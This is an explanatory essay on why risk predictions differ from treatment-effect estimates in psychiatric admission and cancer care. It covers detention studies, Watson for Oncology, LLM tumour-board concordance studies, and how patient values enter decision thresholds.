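
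| | Admitted | Attempts | Sent home | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm plan | 450 | 45 | 50 | 10 |
| No plan | 50 | 1 | 450 | 18 |
| All | 500 | 46 (9.2%) | 500 | 28 (5.6%) |

Admission halves everyone's risk in this example, yet the admitted patients make more attempts. A treatment rule built on these records would send all 1,000 people home. A larger database would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error. Testing the rule on new patients would not expose the error either if the same doctors had chosen whom to admit.

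Some of the 24.0% whom admission appeared to harm may be patients like these. Ross and colleagues had detailed health records and data about where the veterans lived, but an emergency doctor also hears a person's tone of voice and sees who has come with them. Bias could also make admission look more helpful than it was, for example if doctors tended to admit people who were willing to accept help and would have done better anyway.

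### Other evidence on whether admission prevents suicide

In the first week after people leave psychiatric hospitals, their suicide rate is 3,000 per 100,000 person-years, roughly 300 times the global average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* (van Gelderen, Marquard and colleagues, 2026). But hospitals admit people because they are in danger, and as van Gelderen and colleagues point out, patients' illness, rather than the hospital stay, may explain much of the excess.

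Studies that try to adjust for such differences have mostly found no average effect. Sverdrup and colleagues list several, along with two small experiments that also did not detect one, though small experiments can easily miss a real effect on a rare event. *Suicide risk among hospitalized versus discharged deliberate self-harm patients* (Goldman-Mellor, Bhat and colleagues, 2022) used a method closely related to the causal forest and found "no clear evidence that hospitalization reduces suicide risk". Comparisons of whole populations are also inconclusive. *Psychiatric inpatient bed capacity and suicide mortality in Sweden* lists older Danish and Swedish studies in which suicides rose after psychiatric hospitals closed beds, and studies from Finland and Hong Kong that found no such link.

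In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) avoided some of the problem for compulsory admission. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, an emergency doctor who finishes a case usually takes the most urgent patient who has waited longest, so patients are assigned to doctors almost at random. The doctors also vary widely in how often they detain people. Of the 424 in the study, one detained 11% of the people they assessed, while 46 detained everyone.

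Emanuel and colleagues compared people who arrived at the same hospital during similar shifts but happened to see stricter or more lenient doctors. If the two groups are alike, any difference in their later outcomes should come from the stricter doctors' extra detentions. The patients' recorded characteristics did not predict how strict their doctor was, which supports the assumption that the groups are alike. The method estimates the effect of detention only on "judgment call" patients, whom some doctors would detain and others would release. These patients made up about 43% of the 16,630 people in the sample.

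Detention roughly doubled their chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months, from 1.1% to 2.1%. It also raised their chance of being charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%. Emanuel and colleagues found that detained people lost earnings and were more likely to end up in homeless shelters, which may partly explain these increases.

An ordinary regression on the same data had found no significant effect on either outcome. If the only bias were that doctors detain sicker people, removing that bias should have made detention look better, but detention looked worse. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that detention may harm the judgment-call patients and help those whom every doctor would detain, so the two effects cancel out in the average. That would fit the veterans' study, in which the benefit was concentrated among people who had just attempted suicide.

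The paper is preliminary and covers only adults under 65 in a single county who were having their first assessment for compulsory admission. An effect on deaths would also be hard to detect. Strict doctors (at the 95th percentile) detained 93% of their patients and lenient ones (at the 5th) detained 64%, so if detention raised the risk of death among judgment-call patients by one percentage point, strict doctors would have only about three more deaths per 1,000 patients than lenient ones. Still, this is better evidence about cause than a comparison of detained and released patients, because it relies much less on the records being complete.

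### Prognostic and predictive markers in cancer

Oncologists call a marker prognostic if it indicates how a patient's disease is likely to progress, and predictive if it indicates whether a particular treatment will change that course. In these terms, Patient A's 30% risk is a prognostic finding and Patient B's eight-point gain is a predictive one.

Spratt and colleagues built the prostate model behind Artera's test to predict which men would benefit from hormone therapy. In the randomised trial they used to check it, hormone therapy lowered the 15-year risk of distant metastasis by 10.4 percentage points among men with a positive result and by 0.5 points among men with a negative one. That works out to one metastasis prevented for about every 10 men treated in the positive group, compared with one for every 200 in the negative group.

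The model seems to identify men who respond differently to hormone therapy, not just men with more dangerous cancers. The result is also prognostic, because with radiotherapy alone the positive men's risk was about twice that of the negative men, which gave them more to gain from the drugs. However, hormone therapy cut the positive men's risk by 72%. The same proportional cut would have lowered the negative men's risk from 7.4% to about 2.1%, but it fell only to 6.9%.

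This inference is stronger than any Ross and colleagues could draw, because the trial assigned hormone therapy at random. The score comes from a biopsy taken before treatment, so among men with the same score, those who received the drugs and those who didn't should differ only by chance, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. Researchers also know the propensity score used in the causal forest, because the trial's designers set each man's probability of receiving the drugs.

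The result is still uncertain even though the trial was randomised, because splitting a trial into smaller groups leaves more room for chance, and today's patients may respond differently from the men in an old trial. The test's inclusion in the NCCN guidelines doesn't settle whether it can predict response to hormone therapy, because sorting patients by risk is a prognostic use, and a test might do that without predicting who would respond.

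Psychiatry has no comparable trial of a rule for admission. Randomly sending suicidal people home is hard to defend when doctors agree they need admission, though it would be easier to defend when doctors disagree. Alternatively, researchers could randomly choose which emergency departments see the rule's recommendations, then compare suicide attempts among patients from departments that saw them and departments that didn't. That would test the rule as clinicians would use it, including when they ignored it.

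In *Precision Medicine for Suicide Prevention*, Interian, Kimbrel and colleagues (2025) propose developing such rules on large sets of health records and then testing them in smaller trials. They had already reanalysed a trial of mindfulness therapy and found the fewest suicidal events among people randomly assigned to the treatment that an algorithm predicted was best for them. A later study of veterans' records produced a rule for choosing between psychotherapy and antidepressants. The rule might reduce suicide attempts, deaths, admissions and emergency visits by 7.7%. That study tested a different choice, so it doesn't replicate the admission rule. In December 2025, Interian and colleagues still described prospective trials of treatment-matching rules as future work.

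### Learning from past decisions

A model trained to predict admission learns which patients clinicians admitted, as the Amsterdam and Danish models show. Such a model is in effect a propensity score. The causal forest uses a propensity score in its first step to adjust for doctors' habits before estimating a treatment effect. Using the score as advice would instead recommend those same habits to doctors.

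In Pittsburgh, some doctors detained as few as 11% of their patients, while others detained all of them. A model trained on those decisions could predict the typical doctor's choice very well and still recommend detention for many people who would be harmed by it. Its AUROC would not reveal the problem, because that measure counts a correctly predicted detention as a success even when the detention was harmful.

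Better prediction will not by itself lead to individualised treatment, as Bernstorff and Jefsen argue in *Precision psychiatry needs causal inference*, a response to colleagues who think it will. With the two patients at the start, even if doctors knew for certain that A's risk was 30% and B's was 12%, giving the bed to the patient at higher risk would still be the wrong choice.

### Predictions that help to cause the outcome

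Using an accurate prediction to decide treatment can also make patients' outcomes worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to offer palliative radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves treatment for the patients most likely to survive that long. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

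In an invented example, 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones all used to receive radiotherapy. Eighty of the slow group survive six months with or without it, while 50 of the fast group survive with it and 30 without it. After the hospital adopts the model and stops giving the fast group radiotherapy, 20 more people die within six months. The model's AUROC nevertheless rises from 0.66 to 0.75, so someone who monitored only the AUROC would report that the model was working better.

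Calibration would change too, since the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 30% now survive. If the model were retrained on recent patients, it would predict 30%, but this would be accurate only because the hospital has stopped treating patients with these tumours, and it would make treatment look even more pointless. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

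Good models can also appear to get worse when doctors act on their predictions. If the Danish model flags 100 people, 36 of whom would otherwise face compulsory admission, and extra care prevents half of those admissions, its positive predictive value drops from 36% to 18% because the programme succeeded. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that, in the setting they analyse, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed any outcomes, so it was useless for decisions.

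Predictions of compulsory admission are especially prone to being self-fulfilling because the outcome is itself a clinician's decision. If a flag in a patient's records makes the next doctor slightly more willing to detain them, the resulting detention counts as a correct prediction, even if the flag didn't make the patient more ill. Suicide scores could have a similar problem if detention does raise the risk of suicide for patients whose detention is a judgment call. Hospitals would detain the people with high scores, more of them would die, and the deaths would make the scores look accurate.

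### What this means for Ruth and Owen

Ruth's score estimates her risk, so the psychiatrist can't use it to judge whether she is more like Patient A or Patient B. The veterans' study helps somewhat. For people who, like Ruth, had suicidal thoughts but had made no attempt, admission had no clear average benefit and seemed as likely to harm as to help. The comparison is loose, though, because men made 90.3% of the visits in that study and the median age was 53, while Ruth is a 29-year-old woman.

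Ruth is also the kind of patient Emanuel and colleagues studied if her psychiatrist wants to send her home and a colleague would detain her. *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* concludes from their results that doctors should stop detaining people when in doubt, and detain only when they are sure that other clinicians would agree. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one county, but the existing evidence leans towards letting Ruth go home to her sister with an appointment in two days. The psychiatrist should reconsider if it turns out that Ruth took an overdose last night, because that would put her in the group for whom admission was associated with the largest fall in risk.

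Owen's result is relevant to his decision because it predicts how much hormone therapy would help him, and a randomised comparison supports that prediction. Among men with his result, the drugs prevented about one distant metastasis per 200 men over 15 years. That is an average, and Owen may have somewhat more to gain because his risk is unfavourable intermediate. It is for Owen to judge whether lowering his risk of metastasis by half a percentage point, or even two, is worth several months of side effects.

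But if every man with a negative result skips hormone therapy, the overlap disappears, and researchers will no longer be able to learn from hospital records how such men fare with it. Owen can rely on the prediction today because researchers randomly assigned men like him to receive the drugs or go without them. Checking whether the prediction still holds as radiotherapy and the drugs change will require another randomised trial.

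## Agreement with cancer specialists, and why it is not the same as being right

Researchers could check Owen's test against a trial that had randomly assigned men to hormone therapy. Most AI systems that recommend cancer treatments have been evaluated in an easier way. Researchers give the system cases that a tumour board has already discussed and measure its concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation matches the board's.

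A concordance study can be finished in weeks, whereas the trial behind Owen's test needed 15 years of results. But the study treats the board's decision as the correct answer, so when the board makes a mistake, a system that repeats it scores higher than one that avoids it.

Boards also disagree with one another, but Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* that researchers have rarely assessed how consistent boards are. This makes it hard to interpret how often a system agrees with a board. If two good boards would agree on 80% of cases, a system that agrees with one of them 80% of the time matches it as often as the other board would. If the system agreed 95% of the time, it would probably have learned that board's habits.

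A system can often agree with a tumour board without distinguishing between patients. If the board recommends chemotherapy for 70 of 100 patients, a system that recommends it for everyone has a concordance of 70%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, but many studies report only the raw percentage.

Agreement also adds almost no information when the language model and the board follow the same guideline. If both recommend hormone therapy for Owen, the model's answer may show that the board read the guideline correctly, but not that the guideline suits him.

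### Watson for Oncology

The best-known system to be judged by its agreement with cancer specialists was Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and began selling in 2015. It predates LLMs. Doctors entered a patient's details, and Watson sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) reports that Watson's training took more than four years and drew on the NCCN guidelines and the experience of American cancer doctors.

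Zhou and colleagues pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea that compared Watson with tumour boards. Seven of them gave a full breakdown, covering 1,738 patients:

| Watson's rating of the treatment the board chose | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 959 | 55% |
| For consideration | 503 | 29% |
| Not recommended | 166 | 10% |
| Not among Watson's options | 110 | 6% |

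Watson's concordance was therefore 84% if "for consideration" counts as agreement and 55% if it doesn't. The choice made an even larger difference in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019), where concordance among 69 patients was 87% with the broad definition and 46% with the narrow one.

The broad definition is seriously flawed because it counts a case as agreement if the board's choice is among Watson's acceptable options, even if Watson ranked a dangerous treatment above it. A system could raise its score just by listing more options.

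The Korean study is also good evidence that disagreement does not necessarily mean error. The board's choices complied with the NCCN guidelines in 97% of cases and Watson's in roughly 90%, yet Watson recommended the board's regimen less than half the time. The guidelines allow several regimens for many patients, and the board and Watson ranked them differently.

Some of the differences had little to do with medicine. For advanced rectal cancer, both Watson and the Korean board recommended the drug regorafenib, but some patients received an older chemotherapy because regorafenib was expensive and national insurance did not cover it. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* summarises studies in China in which economic constraints were the main reason for disagreement. It also reports concordance of 96% for lung cancer and 81% for colon cancer at an Indian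 tumour board, and about 80% across 590 cases in Thailand.

Agreement was also lower for some cancers than the average. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement across 250 patients at a Shanghai hospital, but only 72% for stage II rectal cancer. In the pooled data, Watson and the boards agreed on only 42% of stage IV stomach cancers, even with the broad definition.

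While hospitals were publishing these figures, IBM had internal slides describing "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to a July 2018 report by the medical news site STAT, which Morris (2018) recounts in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*. The deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division had presented the slides a year before that report, according to the trade site Healthcare Dive, which adds that STAT found no deaths from the advice.

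According to the slides, Watson gave bad advice because IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained it on a few hypothetical patients instead of real ones, and on the recommendations of a few specialists, Becker's Hospital Review reports in *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. IBM had insisted that the advice relied on real patients' data. If the slides were right, comparing Watson with a tumour board in Korea or India partly meant comparing a few New York doctors with local ones.

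The slides are consistent with the concordance studies, because a system can agree with boards in 84% of cases and still give unsafe advice in some of the others, or even in some of the 84%. But the slides show how little a hospital deciding whether to buy Watson could learn from the concordance figures.

TechTarget reports that a major hospital stopped working with Watson's oncology system and that others followed. IBM sold the data and analytics assets of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners in January 2022. AIwire's *IBM Watson Health Finally Sold by IBM After 11 Months of Rumors* (2022) lists the products IBM named in the sale, and Watson for Oncology is not among them.

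### Language models and tumour boards

Researchers have revived the same kind of study to test LLMs. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a systematic review, found 31 studies from 2023 to 2025, covering 3,845 patients. Of these, 29 compared a model's recommendations with a board's decisions, and most of the studies used past cases.

One of the largest recent studies comes from a hospital in Ankara. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026) gave the same summaries of 300 colorectal cancer cases to two Google models, Gemini 2.5 and MedGemma 27B. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and the researchers added the US National Cancer Institute's treatment guidelines to its instructions. MedGemma was trained on medical material but received no guidelines. Gemini chose the same type of treatment as the tumour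 board in 85% of cases, and MedGemma did so in 70% to 74%, depending on its settings.

Two senior members of the board then rated the safety of each recommendation and judged 84% of Gemini's to be safe, which leaves about 49 patients for whom the advice was potentially risky or harmful. Disagreements were more common in stage IV disease, in cancers that had come back and in decisions about surgery, the cases where a board's judgement is most valuable.

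MedGemma's results also show that a model can agree with the board more often without giving many more safe recommendations. When the researchers raised its temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more varied, full agreement with the board rose from 57% to 62%, but the share of safe recommendations rose only from 62.3% to 62.7%.

In a study in Hyderabad, India, a multidisciplinary tumour board and either GPT-4 or GPT-5 assessed the same 106 patients in parallel. The patients had cancers at 21 sites in the body. According to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, the board and the model agreed fully on the main question in 55% of cases, partly in 33% and not at all in 12%. Where they partly agreed, assessors preferred the model's recommendation 21 times and the board's 14 times. Chance could easily produce that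 split, so it is weak evidence that the model was better, but the assessors clearly did not assume the board was right whenever the two differed.

Vrdoljak and colleagues went further and had the board's recommendations graded as well as the models'. They used 100 consecutive lung cancer cases from a hospital in Split, Croatia. For each case, GPT-5-Thinking and a DeepSeek reasoning model read the documents prepared for the board meeting, but not the board's conclusion. Two lung cancer specialists from other hospitals graded each recommendation from 1 to 5 without being told its source.

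In the first 50 cases, GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.90 and the board averaged 4.14. In the other 50, when the board knew that researchers would compare it with AI, the model averaged 4.79 and the board 4.34. Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that the model made higher-quality recommendations than the board.

That conclusion is weaker than it seems, because the two averages measure different things. The board received one overall grade per case, while the model's score was the mean of separate grades for its advice on scans, laboratory tests and treatment. The model did best on scans and tests. Its treatment advice alone averaged 4.82 in the first 50 cases, well above the board's grade, but 4.46 in the second 50, only slightly above the board's 4.34.

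The grades were also unreliable. Before they discussed their differences, the two specialists gave the board's decision the same grade in only 31% of cases (kappa 0.17). When two experts disagree this often about how good a decision was, a half-point difference between a board and a model doesn't mean much. Almost all the grades were also near the maximum, which makes the comparison harder.

The models' worst recommendations are more informative than their average scores. The DeepSeek model averaged about 4.5, which was also higher than the board's average. Yet in 16 of the 100 cases it scored 2 or lower for treatment or usefulness, which the researchers treated as potentially inadequate or unsafe. GPT-5-Thinking scored that low in three. One of the models' recommendations was to give nivolumab, a drug that stimulates the immune system, to a patient with a bulging aorta and a blood clot.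 It did not mention the danger to the blood vessels. Another was to give a treatment meant for slow-growing tumours to a patient whose tumour was aggressive.

A hospital that looked only at the averages would have concluded that the DeepSeek model was at least as good as its board. The study can't show whether the board made fewer dangerous errors, because it analysed only the models' low scores for such errors.

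### Why the results differ

The largest of these recent studies found the lowest concordance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, used a Korean registry of 13,614 people with the most common type of liver cancer. In March 2025 they asked ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 to choose one treatment for each patient. The choices matched the treatment patients had received in 31%, 33% and 27% of cases, respectively. The studies measured different things, so this result does not show that LLMs know much less about liver cancer than about bowel cancer.

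Agreement rates depend heavily on how broad the categories are. In Ankara, Gemini only had to choose the same one of six broad types of action, such as surgery or palliative chemotherapy. In Korea, a model could be marked wrong for choosing one drug when the patient had received another of the same general kind. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* shows the effect within a single study of 17 patients. In 94% of cases, a small Google model, gemma-3-12b, agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure, but it agreed on the first choice of treatment in only 35%.

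Studies also differ in what they compare the model with. The Korean registry records the treatment patients received, not what a board recommended. If a doctor recommended surgery and the patient refused, a model that also recommended surgery would count as wrong. The other studies avoid this problem, though a board's recommendation can fail to account for what the patient wants just as easily as a model's can.

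The information given to the models also varied between studies. In Split, they received real reports, some incomplete or out of order, while the Ankara researchers wrote a standard summary of each case. Writing such a summary involves deciding which facts matter, which is part of the board's job. In Korea, the models received only a table of facts such as tumour size and liver function. The table didn't show where in the liver the tumour was, although this often determines whether a surgeon can remove it. The researchers also asked the models to fill in a treatment column for a whole file of patients, which may have led them to apply a few simple rules instead of considering each patient.

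Access to guidelines probably helps, but the evidence is less clear than the gap between Gemini and MedGemma suggests. Gemini had the guidelines and MedGemma didn't, but Gemini is also a different and probably much larger model. The Ankara researchers acknowledge they could not separate the two explanations. The Korean models also had guidelines, so guidelines alone don't guarantee high concordance.

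Results can also depend on the type of answer and how people judge it. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, which used data from at least four institutions, clinicians rated LLM-written summaries between 3.6 and 4.6 out of 5, but the LLMs' recommendations only between 2.0 and 3.6. The ratings for recommendations were far below the grades in Split, but the studies used different models and cases, so it's impossible to say how much of the gap comes from stricter graders. A hospital should be cautious about applying any of these figures to its own patients.

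### Survival when doctors and models disagreed

Yang and colleagues had data on how long patients lived, which most concordance studies lack. They compared patients whose treatment matched a model's recommendation with those whose treatment did not. The table shows their results for ChatGPT 4o. The last column gives the hazard ratio, which is the death rate among matched patients divided by the rate among the others, adjusted for recorded differences between the groups. A value below 1 means that matched patients died at a lower rate.

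| Stage | Patients | Treatment matched | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (A) | 4,064 | 28% | 0.74 |
| Intermediate (B) | 5,265 | 39% | 1.01 |
| Advanced (C) | 4,285 | 24% | 1.65 |

Agreement between the models and doctors was low in both early and advanced disease, and highest in between. The ASCO Post reported more disagreement in late-stage disease, and there was some difference, but the contrast in survival was more striking. When their treatment matched the model's choice, patients with early cancer did better and patients with advanced cancer did much worse.

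Patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation differed from the other patients to begin with, so comparing the two groups does not show that doctors should follow the model in early disease and ignore it in advanced disease. In early disease, ChatGPT often recommended surgery for patients whose doctors had chosen gentler treatments, such as destroying the tumour with heat or blocking its blood supply. The patients who did not receive the recommended treatment were about three years older on average and had weaker livers. Doctors had probably avoided surgery because these patients were less likely to survive it.

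An invented example shows how this could make bad advice look good. A model recommends surgery for 100 patients with early liver cancer. Doctors operate on the 50 with healthier livers, and 35 of them survive five years. The other 50 get a gentler treatment, and 20 survive, but only 15 would have survived with surgery. The five-year survival rate is therefore 70% among patients whose treatment matched the model's advice and 40% among the rest, even though following the advice for everyone would have reduced the number of survivors from 55 to 50.

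In advanced disease, the bias was in the opposite direction. The models tended to recommend drugs or comfort care, and the patients who received them were often the sickest. Among patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's choice, 62% had cancer that had spread beyond the liver, compared with 24% of the others. Doctors often treated the liver tumour directly in patients whose liver still worked well and whose cancer had not spread far, and those patients would probably have lived longer whichever treatment they received.

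Yang and colleagues adjusted for such differences in several ways, and the contrast between stages shrank but remained. After adjustment, the hazard ratio rose from 0.63 to between 0.74 and 0.85 in early disease, and fell from 2.27 to between 1.51 and 1.65 in advanced disease. If the recorded differences explain that much, unrecorded ones could explain much of the rest. The registry lacked several facts that doctors use, including the tumour's exact position, other illnesses and the patient's wishes.

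The researchers also compared patients who had received the same treatment. Those whose treatment matched the model's choice did not consistently live longer than the rest, which is what one would expect if the overall pattern came largely from who received which treatment.

The study therefore can't show whether the doctors or the models were right when they disagreed. Yang and colleagues rule out a causal conclusion, although they suggest that LLMs could support decisions in straightforward early disease. That may be true, but the survival figures are not good evidence for it.

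### Better tests

A better study would start by making sure graders can't tell which recommendations came from the AI. Even without labels, they could tell a short meeting note from a long answer with neat sections, so someone should rewrite both in the same format. Specialists from other hospitals should then grade them on the same scale. The Ankara study's graders were not independent, because they belonged to the board whose decisions served as the correct answers.

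Researchers could also send each case to two independent boards. Suppose the boards agree on 75 of 100 cases, and a model matches them on 70 of those and matches one board on 20 of the other 25. Its concordance with either board alone might be only about 80%, but it would recommend something neither board chose in only ten cases. Those ten deserve the closest scrutiny. The boards could still share a mistake, but researchers would know how much specialists normally disagree.

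Errors should count according to the harm they could do. If one model has ten trivial differences from the board and another has five dangerous ones, the second scores higher on concordance. Weighting the errors can correct this. With a weight of 1 for a trivial difference and 20 for a dangerous one, the first model scores 10 and the second scores 100, where lower is better. Someone has to choose the weights, and doctors and patients may disagree about them, but ordinary concordance also uses weights, since it gives every error a weight of 1.

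An LLM's answers can vary, so tests should also repeat each question, which the researchers in Split did not do. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* describes a study that ran each of 30 cases through GPT-5.4 Thinking on three different days and used the majority answer. The minority answers also matter for safety, because a doctor who asks once might receive one of them.

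None of this would show whether patients do better. To find out, researchers would need to assign patients at random to a board that sees the model's advice or to one that doesn't, and compare survival, side effects and quality of life. The trial would have to be very large if the advice rarely changed anything. In the head and neck study, the models' answers substantially improved the board's recommendation for only one of the 17 patients, by revealing that an examination was missing. If advice changed treatment for 6% of patients and raised their five-year survival from 50% to 60%, survival across all patients would rise by 0.6 percentage points. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that increase.

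A more practical trial would include only patients for whom the board and the model disagree, and randomly assign each patient to one of the two recommendations. With the same ten-point difference in survival, about 400 patients in each group would be enough. Random assignment would be ethical only when independent specialists considered both options acceptable, so the trial could not test the model's most dangerous advice. But unlike the Korean study, it would show whether these patients live longer with the board's recommendation or the model's.

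No randomised trial of LLM advice to tumour boards appears to have reported patient outcomes by October 2026. In July 2026, Vrdoljak and colleagues described even the simpler comparison, between boards that use a model's recommendations and boards that don't, as future work.

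## Value judgements inside a treatment recommendation

A treatment recommendation depends on how likely each outcome is and how much each one matters. Data about past patients can help check the probabilities, but they can't settle how much a particular patient should mind losing his libido. People also differ in how much illness or lost freedom they would accept for a better chance of survival. Some patients would therefore be right to refuse a model's recommendation, even if a trial showed that patients live longer when doctors follow the model instead of a tumour board.

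### The decision threshold

In 1975 two American doctors, Pauker and Kassirer, published a formula that separates the probability from the weighing of benefit against harm. It applies to any action, such as admission, that would help some patients and only harm the others. Let *p* be the probability that the action would help the patient, *B* the benefit to a patient it helps, and *H* the harm to a patient who did not need it.

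1. The expected benefit of acting is *p × B*.
2. The expected harm is *(1 − p) × H*.
3. Acting is worthwhile if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm.
4. Solving for *p* gives the decision threshold:

*act when p > H ÷ (H + B)*

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*, so no one needs to define a unit for either. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If it is three times the harm, the threshold is 25%.

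If a patient's *p* is 15%, admitting 100 patients like this would help 15 and needlessly harm 85. If each needless admission counts as one unit of harm and each helpful one as nine units of benefit, the total benefit is 135 units against 85 units of harm, so the patient should be admitted. If each helpful admission counts as only three units, the total benefit is 45 units, so the patient should go home. Two psychiatrists could agree on every fact about this patient and still disagree about admission because they weigh its benefits and harms differently.

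Clinicians usually do this weighing by intuition. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when they think it fairly unlikely. But they want to be almost certain that a suspicious patch on a lung is cancer before giving chemotherapy.

The formula is easy to misuse with a risk score, because *p* is the probability that the action would help, not the probability of the bad outcome. The patient who had a 12% risk of a suicide attempt at home and a 4% risk in hospital has a *p* of 8%, assuming that admission never provokes an attempt. A hospital with a threshold of 10% would wrongly admit this patient if it used the 12% figure. For Ruth, a model like Sheu's would imply a risk of about 12 in 100, which is likewise only an upper limit on *p*.

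The formula can also be used to work out how a given cut-off weighs benefit against harm. Anyone who acts at a cut-off of 2% is treating the benefit as 49 times the harm. In the invented example where 2% of flagged patients would die by suicide, suppose admission would prevent half of those deaths. Then *p* is 1%, and admitting everyone flagged makes sense only if preventing one death outweighs the harm of 99 unnecessary admissions. Perhaps it does, but whoever chose the cut-off should have to defend that judgement.

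### Who sets the ratio for Ruth

Suppose Ruth's *p* really were 15%. She should stay in hospital if the right ratio is nine to one, and go home to her sister if it is three to one, so the recommendation depends on who chooses the ratio.

A developer who builds a cut-off into the software chooses it for the patient without knowing anything about her. Some developers may not notice they are doing this. A rule that recommends whichever option has the lower estimated chance of a suicide attempt gives no weight to the harm of being in hospital, so it would recommend admitting someone even to lower their risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

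The hospital has interests of its own. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* says the costs in such a calculation can be medical, monetary or psychosocial, and can include lost opportunities. A hospital with one free bed may reasonably consider the next patient who will need it. But that is a judgement about how to share beds rather than what is good for Ruth, and if the software combines both in one recommendation, her psychiatrist can't tell them apart.

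The psychiatrist may fear blame for a death far more than blame for an unnecessary admission, which would raise the ratio for reasons unrelated to Ruth's welfare. Some of the wide variation between the doctors in Pittsburgh may exist because they weighed the outcomes differently rather than because they estimated the danger differently.

The obvious objection to using Ruth's own values is that someone who is thinking of killing herself may currently undervalue her own survival. This is a serious reason to doubt her view of *B*, but a much weaker reason to ignore her view of *H*, because she probably knows better than anyone what a week on a ward would do to her job, her sleep and her willingness to ask for help again. As a sensible compromise, the psychiatrist could give her survival the very high value that most people give their own, and rely largely on her to judge the harm of admission.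 If she has been through this before, she could also have set out her priorities while she was well. The law sometimes lets clinicians detain a patient who refuses admission, but they still have to decide which ratio to use.

### How much benefit cancer patients require

Cancer patients differ widely in how they weigh the same facts. A treatment that lowers the chance of recurrence by three percentage points suits a patient who would accept it for a one-point gain, but not a patient who requires five. By the formula, the first patient values avoiding a recurrence at about 99 times the burden of treatment, and the second at about 19 times. A system that recommends the treatment to both is wrong for the second patient, even if its three-point estimate is accurate.

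Both kinds of patient are common. *Adjuvant Systemic Therapy in Older Breast Cancer Women* describes a systematic review of studies on chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery. In that review, a 1% improvement in the chance of survival or cure was enough for 50% of women, and a 5% improvement was enough for 72%. A three-point gain would therefore be enough for between 50% and 72% of them.

Melanoma patients' preferences vary even more. *Preferences of German and Swiss melanoma patients for toxicities versus melanoma recurrence* asked patients to imagine that 70 people would relapse without treatment, and to say how many of those relapses a drug with severe side effects would have to prevent for them to take it. The median answer was 35, but answers ranged from 0 to 70.

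The survival gain a patient wants from treatment can also depend on their starting chance of survival. According to the limbic, a medical news site, patients asked about three extra months of chemotherapy commonly wanted five-year survival to rise by 15 percentage points if it started at 65%, but by only five points if it started at 85%. A system that asked each patient for one minimum gain and applied it at every starting rate would misrepresent these patients' preferences.

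Some evidence also suggests that decisions shape preferences, as well as the reverse. Jansen, Kievit and colleagues (2001), in *Patients' preferences for adjuvant chemotherapy in early-stage breast cancer*, interviewed 38 Dutch women who had agreed to have chemotherapy and 38 whose doctors had not advised it. The interviewers described an 80% chance of staying free of cancer for five years without chemotherapy and a 90% chance with it, then raised or lowered the second figure to find the smallest gain for which each woman would accept chemotherapy. The median was 1 percentage point among women who were going to have chemotherapy and 12 points among the others.

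This gap existed before treatment started, so good experiences of chemotherapy can't explain it. Jansen and colleagues think the women had reconciled themselves to the decision already made. But the women having chemotherapy were also 13 years younger on average, and more of them had children at home, so the study is weak evidence about the cause. Still, if the explanation is even partly right, asking patients what they value after showing them a recommendation will make the recommendation look better suited to them than it is.

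### Rankings and cut-offs that leave the patient out

Watson for Oncology ranked treatments by how long patients were likely to survive free of disease. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist McDougall argued that this threatened to bring back paternalism, with the computer replacing the doctor as the one who knows best. The ranking applied the same value to every patient, although some would accept a shorter life for more comfort. It also didn't show doctors and patients that it depended on a value judgement, so they might take it as purely factual.

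Suppose one treatment has a five-year survival rate of 62% and leaves 30% of patients with permanent numbness in their hands, while another has a survival rate of 60% and leaves 5% with numbness. Ranking them by survival puts the first on top for everyone, even though a pianist might sensibly choose the second.

One could object that the pianist can still say so when the doctor presents the list, especially as Watson also supplied information about side effects. McDougall answered that patients' values should determine the ranking, and that starting the discussion from a finished list already reduces the patient's part in it. She offered no evidence that Watson's users behaved this way. The Dutch interviews make her worry more plausible, though they involved no software.

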